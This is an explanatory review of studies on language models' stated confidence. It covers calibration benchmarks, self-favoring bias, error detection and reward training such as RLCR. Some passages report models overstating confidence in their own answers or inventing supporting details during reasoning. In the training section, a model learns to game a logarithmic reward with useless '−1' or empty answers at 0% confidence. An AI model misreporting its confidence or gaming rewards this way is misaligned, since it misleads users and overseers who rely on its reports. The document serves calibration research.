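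He concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit to the answer that is separate from evidence about whether it is right. The results also allow a less striking interpretation, in which the model estimates correctness with a random error on each question and uses the same estimate for both the rating and the decision. The error would then predict the decision but not correctness, as the remainder did. Random error can't easily explain why the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell as low as 0.40 in one case, but misleading cues could. The test shows that something unrelated to accuracy influences both the ratings and the decisions, but not whether it is a separate signal or a flaw in the model's estimate of its accuracy.

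The part of a model's stated confidence that is separate from output probability affects its behavior, whatever that part represents. Kumaran took the pattern for stated confidence in Gemma 4, removed what it shared with the pattern for output probability, and steered the model with the rest. Steering toward low confidence made the model withhold more answers.

The two papers' findings are compatible because one concerns where stated confidence comes from and the other what it tracks. A model can evaluate its answer immediately, store the result and report it later, even if the evaluation relies on cues only loosely related to the truth. People's feeling of rightness works much the same way when it depends on how easily an answer came to mind. Kumaran suggests looking for the corresponding cues in language models. He also stresses that stated confidence carries some information about correctness,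 though less than about what the model will do.

### Favoring its own answers

A language model's confidence in an answer depends partly on whose answer it appears to be, which has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. A chat model receives a conversation with markers that separate its own messages from the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models and GPT-5.2. They presented the same answers to multiple-choice questions as either the model's or the user's, and measured the model's confidence in three ways. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

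| Measure of confidence | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of judging the answer true | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal rating, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Each question had four options and one right answer, so a consistent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The open models' average total ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared to come from the user, and from about 198% to 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. Attributing the answers to the user reduced overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

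The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong, and the model would probably never have given many of them. The bias therefore depends on who appears to have given the answer, even if they didn't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it would only have given an answer it was confident in. Part of the difference might come from the wording, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The bias also appeared on open-ended questions and math problems.

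Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found a related bias in whether models change their answers (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They measured confidence from output probabilities, so their results don't directly concern stated confidence.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a given accuracy, and chose again. Its first answer was either shown to it or replaced with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was shown. When the answer was shown and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high on average. When the answer was hidden, its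 average confidence was almost exactly right.

The researchers tested several explanations for the model's bias toward keeping a visible answer. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the model changed a wrong answer attributed to it about 75% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the visible answer. The bias also persisted when the prompt included all the facts the model needed, so it doesn't arise merely because the model gives more weight to the prompt than to what it has learned. The bias disappeared only when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model. The model being tested then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

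Gemma could also be too easily swayed. Suppose it is 70% confident, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should drop to

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

When its first answer was hidden, the model reacted to opposing advice on average 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, while its reaction to agreement was close to correct. An overreaction of that size to opposing advice would lower its confidence from 70% to about 46%, enough to change its answer. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but deference alone can't explain why the model tends to stick to an answer presented as its own.

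Neither study looked at activations, so it isn't clear whether the bias affects the evaluation a model makes right after answering or only how the model later uses it.

### Detecting its own errors

A model that can evaluate its own answers might be able to recognize mistakes without outside help. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most likely next token, and got 75.5% right. It then received each answer back, labeled it correct or incorrect, and answered the question again.

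The model approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, measured as d′, was 1.67. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, with a d′ of 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones. Its own mistakes are probably harder to catch because they are the wrong answers it finds most plausible.

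The researchers argue that a model relying only on output probability couldn't detect its own errors, because the answer it chose is always the one with the highest probability. That argument works for a choice between two options, where the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%. But on an open question, the most likely answer might have a probability of only 20%, and a model could reject it as probably wrong from that probability alone.

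The results for wrong answers are more convincing. Output probability didn't predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the model's earlier stated confidence did (0.74). Activations at the line break, before the model was asked to check its answer, predicted the rejections even better (0.96). As with the decision to withhold an answer, these figures measure how predictable the model's verdict is, not whether it is right.

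The model seems to have some information about the right answer available after its first answer. Its accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt. It chose its tokens without randomness, so sampling luck can't explain the gain, although the new prompt could have helped it retrieve an answer it had missed. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The researchers tried to predict these successes in 856 cases. Stated confidence and the other outward signals did no better than chance, while line-break activations predicted them weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61. The activations were more predictive in Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.77.

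In a repeat of the patching experiment with 1,000 questions, scrambling the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break alone brought it back to 0.89. But erasing only the line break didn't lower d′, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. The model therefore doesn't depend on the line break, though it is a convenient place to observe the evaluation.

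Kumaran led this study and the studies on stored confidence, commitment and changes of mind, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Replications by other groups would be especially valuable for the claims about what happens inside the models.

### Whether this is introspection

Introspection usually means learning about one's own mental states directly, rather than by observing one's own behavior. These experiments provide some evidence that language models can do this, because a model's stated confidence depends on an internal state that exists before anyone asks for a rating, and changing that state changes the rating.

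But the rating may misdescribe the internal state that causes it. A model might give 90% confidence that an answer is right when the underlying state has more to do with whether the model will keep that answer. Kumaran warns that this could affect other research that relies on models' descriptions of themselves.

It's also unclear whether the model is evaluating itself or just evaluating text. In the experiments on stored confidence, the researchers pasted an answer the model had given earlier into a new prompt. They point out that the activations at the line break are exactly the same as if the model had just written the answer, because activations depend only on the preceding text. The same words in the same place would therefore get the same evaluation even if a person had typed them.

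A better test of introspection would check whether a model judges its own answers more accurately than an equally capable model given the same text. Kadavath and colleagues found a slight advantage of this kind when two models predicted, from the question alone, whether they and each other would answer correctly. To test confidence in an answer already given, the comparison would have to use answers that both models rate as equally plausible, because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

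## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Language models that state their confidence as a percentage are usually overconfident, though the amount varies greatly with the questions and the model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. For most questions, the model wrote a short explanation, chose an answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. Average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right.

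That average gap of 9 percentage points means little because the tasks differ so much, though it happens to match the gap Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found when people answered two-choice questions. The table shows the 11 models' mean result on each set.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82% | 94% |
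| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |

The models showed the hard-easy effect also found in people. They were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test.

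The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got about 96% right and were 94% confident. The other seven got 37% right and were 78% confident, so their accuracy was 59 points lower but their confidence was only 16 points lower. Whether a question counts as hard therefore depends on the model. The set of puzzles is also small, because the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable answer.

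The models got 82% of the true-or-false questions right but were overconfident by 10 points, whereas people who score that high are usually underconfident. Eight of the 11 models scored between 83% and 86%. Such similar scores may mean that some of the official answers are wrong or ambiguous, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are.

For HaluEval, the prompt instead supplied an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked for the probability that it was right. About half of the answers were deliberately wrong. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied answers a 96% probability of being right, while o3 gave them 54%. Some of the overconfidence may come from the prompt, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer higher when it appears to be their own. The table shows confidence that the supplied answer is right. The overall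 figure of 88% is higher than most of the table would suggest, probably because it measures confidence in whichever verdict the model favored, including "wrong".

### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that they could calculate the true chance that each answer was right. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death and states how likely it is that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables then provide the true chance:

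P(correct) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ

The sum covers every age i within the allowed distance of the prediction. Sᵢ is the chance that the person reaches age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. If 3% of such people die at each of the ages 81, 82 and 83, a prediction of 82 has a 9% chance of being within a year of the actual age at death.

The researchers make a question harder by narrowing the allowed distance, so nobody has to choose tricky questions, and luck doesn't affect the measured accuracy. Both problems complicated the research on people. The hard-easy effect was still large. When the allowed distance was one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

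Michael and colleagues compared five models that their makers sell as reasoning models with six "chat" models.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

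The two groups' predictions were almost equally good, so the difference comes from their confidence. For the last row, the researchers measured a question's difficulty by the best chance any prediction could have of being right. A model that gave the same confidence to every question would score about 10 points on that row, as did Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the study. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty.

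Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this in the written explanations. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But it found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than that of any chat model, so memorization doesn't explain the whole difference between the reasoning and chat models.

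LifeEval tests a narrow kind of confidence, because the uncertainty comes from how much lifetimes vary, not from gaps in what the model knows. A model could do well on it by knowing how ages at death are distributed and still be unable to tell which of its trivia answers are wrong.

### Newer models and one human tester

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that developers can't train models on them. The questions cover four areas: imagining physical events, precise calculation, recalling exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The study lists 15 models, counting GPT-5 three times because it ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Each answered every question three times. One human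 volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

A person who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The last column of the table gives the score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy every time. This score is the term O in Murphy's decomposition.

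| | Share right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
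| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The volunteer had the lowest ECE and almost the best Brier score, despite getting fewer questions right than the leading models. Varying confidence from question to question, rather than giving the same figure every time, halved the volunteer's Brier score from 0.208 to 0.105. It lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score by about a quarter but didn't improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which would have been the same with a confidence of 69% on every question.

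One person can't represent people in general. The person's internet access also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because someone who finds an answer online learns both the answer and that it is right. A fair human baseline would require many people working under the same conditions as the models.

On the "unknowable" questions, models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. The volunteer got 28% of them right, about what guessing would produce. The models' answers may have reflected useful information, such as which colors are common for kiosks, that their stated confidence did not take into account.

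The results also suggest that some of Michael and colleagues' findings are out of date. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three did worse on this test than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Later versions mostly did better. Claude Opus's Brier score fell from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. Part of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, but ECE also fell, from 0.124 in version 4.1 to 0.069 in 4.6. The average overconfidence of models from 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor estimate of current models' overconfidence.

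A newer model isn't always better calibrated, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, was among the newest that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, but it had by far the worst score. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either about 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether its answers were right.

### When the model has to find the evidence

Someone who asks a model about a folder of documents needs to know whether it has found the right ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested this with leading models from six companies. The models worked as agents and could search files and run code before answering. Each of the 41 tasks required them to combine facts from invented financial documents. Each model tried each task three times with a folder containing only the relevant documents and three times with a folder that also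 contained many irrelevant ones.

When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged 98%, but it was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated, averaging 92% confidence and 89% accuracy. When irrelevant documents were also present, GPT-5.6 Sol was 98% confident and right 79% of the time. Fable 5 was 88% confident and right 81% of the time, counting only answers for which it stated a confidence level as a number.

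On an easier quiz about reading charts, both models got 97% right. GPT-5.6 Sol was 98% confident and looked almost perfectly calibrated, while Fable 5 was 89% confident and looked underconfident. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was almost the same on the document tasks, where it made many more mistakes. It was well calibrated on the charts because the quiz was easy, not because it adjusted its confidence to the difficulty.

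These figures are imprecise because there were only 41 tasks, and repeating a task three times doesn't make it three independent tests. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. When the folder included irrelevant documents, the six models gave at least 80% confidence to 72% of the answers that the grader marked wrong. After a provisional regrading, the share dropped to about 50%, so the models were still often confident when wrong.

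### Whether longer reasoning helps

The reasoning models in LifeEval seemed better calibrated than the chat models, but this does not establish that reasoning improves calibration, because the study did not compare fast answers with slow ones. "Reasoning" and "chat" are marketing categories, and the prompt asked models in both groups to explain their answers briefly. The study counted Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, although it can produce a long reasoning trace. The models in the two groups also differed in size and training, either of which might affect calibration.

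*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) appears to show the opposite. The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors label many findings with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. They hid the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them. They then converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and called the model overconfident if its average was higher than the experts'. The model was overconfident by 6% without a reasoning trace and by 21% when it could use up to 384 tokens to reason.

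But the label is the model's first-order judgment, and the study didn't ask the model how likely that judgment was to be right. The model could guess "high confidence" while giving that guess only a 40% chance of matching the experts' label. The study therefore found that Gemini exaggerated scientists' certainty more when it reasoned longer, which is a problem for anyone who asks it about climate science. The study didn't find that Gemini became more overconfident in its own answers, so it doesn't contradict the LifeEval results.

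Longer reasoning didn't consistently improve the model's accuracy. It was 41.7% without reasoning, rose to 45.0% with a short reasoning trace, fell to 35.7% with a budget of 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens. Allowing the model to search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%, perhaps because it could find the original statements with their labels.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, came closer to measuring second-order confidence, though they didn't ask the models for a number. They gave factual questions to 14 reasoning models that couldn't look anything up, and varied how long each model reasoned. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

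More reasoning didn't consistently make most models more accurate, and it often led them to attempt more questions. On one set of questions, the share that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points at higher reasoning effort. About 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. Grok-3 mini instead made fewer errors with longer reasoning, mostly because it said "I don't know" more often.

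The researchers suggest that a model can become convinced of its own guess over a long reasoning trace. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a scientist had received an honor "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" of the year and gave it as its answer, which was wrong. The researchers also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through a trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so 17% of a high-effort trace is more tokens than 46% of a low-effort one.

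Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical explanation for the lack of improvement. If a fact can't be worked out from other facts, as with an obscure person's birthday, reasoning can't add information the model lacks. It may help the model retrieve stored information, and the researchers note that some reasoning can still be better than none. Beyond that point, a longer trace gives the model more opportunities to reverse its decision about whether to answer, without adding evidence.

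The closest comparison of stated confidence comes from ConfidenceBench, because GPT-5 answered the same questions at different levels of effort.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |

Moving from low to standard effort improved the Brier score by 0.024, which is suggestive because scores typically varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs. Moving from standard to high effort made a negligible difference, with no further gain. This fits the idea that some reasoning helps and more adds little, but the result comes from one model on 200 questions.

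Even GPT-5's low setting allows some reasoning. To find out how well calibrated a model's fast judgments are, researchers would have to ask the same model for its answer and confidence both with and without a reasoning trace. None of these comparisons does that for a model's confidence in its own answers.

### Predicting success before trying

All the ratings so far concern an answer that the model had already given or at least seen. Confidence stated before an attempt would be useful for deciding whether to give a model a task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate, from the description alone, their chance of completing computer tasks such as repairing software or configuring a server. One was GLM-5.2, a large open model, and the other two have about nine billion parameters each. Each model tried each task 32 times, which gives a much better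 estimate of its true chance of success than a single attempt.

| | Overconfidence, easier set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

In one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its prediction, but Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

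The hard-easy effect was small here. Average success was 10 to 24 points lower on the harder set, but overconfidence rose by only 2 or 3 points, so the models must have lowered their predictions by most of the drop in success. Their predictions were still much too high on both sets.

### A hundred open problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's confidence before it attempted problems that no one was known to have solved. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The list was to include only problems that the model had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. The model then stated a probability for each.

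The model then worked on the problems for almost three weeks, using web search, calculations and several copies of itself in parallel. The researchers excluded eight problems that turned out to have been solved before the model gave its probabilities, three that weren't clear true-or-false questions, and two that the model "solved" only because the list's wording omitted a necessary condition.

If the model's probabilities had been right, it would have solved about 54 of the remaining 87 problems, but it solved nine. The researchers checked the solutions with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

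| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Mean confidence was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%, so the model was overconfident by 51 points. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying "50%" every time, or the roughly 0.09 by saying "10%".

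The ratings still helped distinguish the problems the model solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%), but only five of the other 70 (7%).

With only nine successes, however, that AUROC is uncertain. The margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction by a standard approximation, so the true value could be close to chance or very good. Even that margin assumes the problems are independent, but one method solved three related problems and another solved two, so five of the nine successes came from two ideas.

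High ratings often reflected a real feature of a problem, such as a structure the model could exploit. The model's typical mistake was to treat a plausible first step as nearly a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

### What choosing its own problems does to the result

The model chose the problems partly by how likely it thought it was to solve them, which can make it overconfident on the chosen problems even if its estimates are right on average. Imagine 1,000 open problems, each of which a model has a 10% chance of solving. It rates 100 of them at 60% and the other 900 at about 4.4%, so its average estimate is 10%, which is correct. But if it lists only the problems it rated at 50% or more, the list will contain just those 100, and it will solve about 10% of them despite being 60% confident on each.

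A calibrated model would have passed this test even though the problems were selected for their high ratings. If a model solves 60% of all the problems that it rates at 60%, it will also solve about 60% of them when they appear on a list of its most promising problems. The study is therefore strong evidence that this model's high ratings for open conjectures were much too high. It can't show how overconfident the model is about open conjectures in general, because there are no results for problems that it rated below 50%. The figure of 51 points probably overstates the model's general overconfidence.

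Asking for exactly 100 problems may have added to the overconfidence. A model that can't find enough problems above the threshold can fill the list by rating doubtful ones slightly higher, and nearly half of the 87 ratings were between 50% and 59%. Open conjectures are also a difficult set, since mathematicians tend to solve the easy ones first.

The threshold could also make the model's discrimination look worse than it is. If the model would have failed almost all the problems it rated at 5%, including them would have raised its AUROC.

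### How much information the ratings contain

Because AUROC also depends on how well a model performs the task, Servajean and Servajean measured metacognitive efficiency, meta-d′/d′, in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed the word "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task.

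Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90 across the nine combinations of model and task, below the value of 1 for an ideal first-order observer. GPT-5 was more efficient than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 0.16 on positive and negative sentences and by 0.21 on speech and writing. GPT-5 ran with a reasoning trace and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without one, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning.

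AUROC correlated at 0.9 with d′ across the nine combinations and sometimes gave a misleading ranking. DeepSeek's model had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral's had on speech and writing, but lower efficiency. DeepSeek's model looked better at recognizing its mistakes mainly because its task was easier. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, while efficiency did not.

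These results don't measure calibration. They come from simple two-choice tasks, so they may not apply to open-ended questions or long projects. No people did the same tasks, so the results can't show whether the models recognize their mistakes better than people do.

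## Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. The standard reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, does not train the model to report its confidence honestly, but a small change to the formula fixes this.

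### Why right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If it has a 10% chance of guessing an obscure date correctly, guessing scores 0.1 points on average, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model said it was 10% or 100% confident.

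In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model reported near-certainty about almost every answer. Its ECE was 0.37, the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence.

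Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the tests developers use to compare models create the same incentive, since most of them also give no credit for admitting ignorance. They proposed announcing a confidence threshold, t, with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering.

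Such a penalty discourages wild guesses, but it treats a 76% chance and a 99% chance alike. Damani and colleagues tried a similar reward that gave one point for a right answer, half a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. After training, they told the model never to decline and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than with the right-or-wrong reward.

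### A reward for honest confidence

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. They believed this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated confidence in its own answers that way. They set the target confidence for each training question to the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions. In *ConfTuner* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues object that this treats all the questions in a group as equivalent. If a model gets 60% of a group right, even an unusually hard question in it gets a target of 60%.

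A proper scoring rule avoids the problem because it needs only the outcome of each answer. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence q with its answer, and the researchers subtract the squared error from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

As before, c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 100% earns 1 and a wrong one at 100% earns −1. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

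p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. At p = 0.7, honestly reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.45 for reporting 50% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

Damani and colleagues prove that the model earns the most reward, on average, by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting its chance of being right. An answer with chance p of being right earns p² on average when the model reports p as its confidence, so a likelier answer earns more. Giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0.

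The theorem holds only if the reward for a right answer is large enough to cover any extra penalty the answer could get for being right instead of wrong at the same stated confidence. For the squared error at confidence q, that extra penalty is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. If the squared error counted double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, and the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0.

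### Why the logarithmic score can fail

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the squared error, the reward becomes 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. A coin-flip answer reported honestly at 50% earns an average of 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0%, still earns 0. A deliberately wrong answer therefore earns more than any honestly reported answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers would lower that threshold but never remove it.

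Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task. Each question listed up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and the model had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer "−1" with 0% confidence if it was unsure. When trained with the squared error, the model predicted 34% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to answer "−1" nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

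On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the squared error (59.5% versus 62.1%), and it showed no sign of giving wrong answers on purpose. The researchers think the problem depends on the data and the model's size. The toy prompt also suggested the useless answer, whereas a model answering ordinary questions would have to discover the trick itself.

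Even the squared error fails if the model gets no reward for right answers. When the researchers took the model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on calibration alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Training only the part of the response that follows the answer prevented this, but the model's confidence then barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 on HotpotQA.

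### What the training achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed in writing what might be wrong with its answer and stated its confidence. The researchers then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions, with the necessary paragraphs included, and on six other sets of questions.

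They also compared RLCR with a separate confidence classifier, a second seven-billion-parameter model trained with log loss to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
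| Same model with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with no clear loss of accuracy, given a margin of error of about 3 points for each accuracy figure. The right-or-wrong reward also lowered ECE on HotpotQA compared with the untrained model, but only because accuracy rose toward the model's confidence, which was already too high. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the right-or-wrong reward increased ECE.

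The models' confidence in rival answers to the same question also became more coherent. After RLCR, their confidence levels for these answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, as they should. On unfamiliar tasks, the totals were still too high, but lower than after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

The written analysis improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses became less than half as long. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even without the analysis, the RLCR model reasoned before answering, so these results don't show whether the training would calibrate fast judgments.

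The size of the improvement depends on the model. The same training lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in the newer Qwen3-8B.

### How much error remains on unfamiliar tasks

The average ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.21, less than half of 0.46 but still large, and it varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Share right after RLCR | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, RLCR |
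|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
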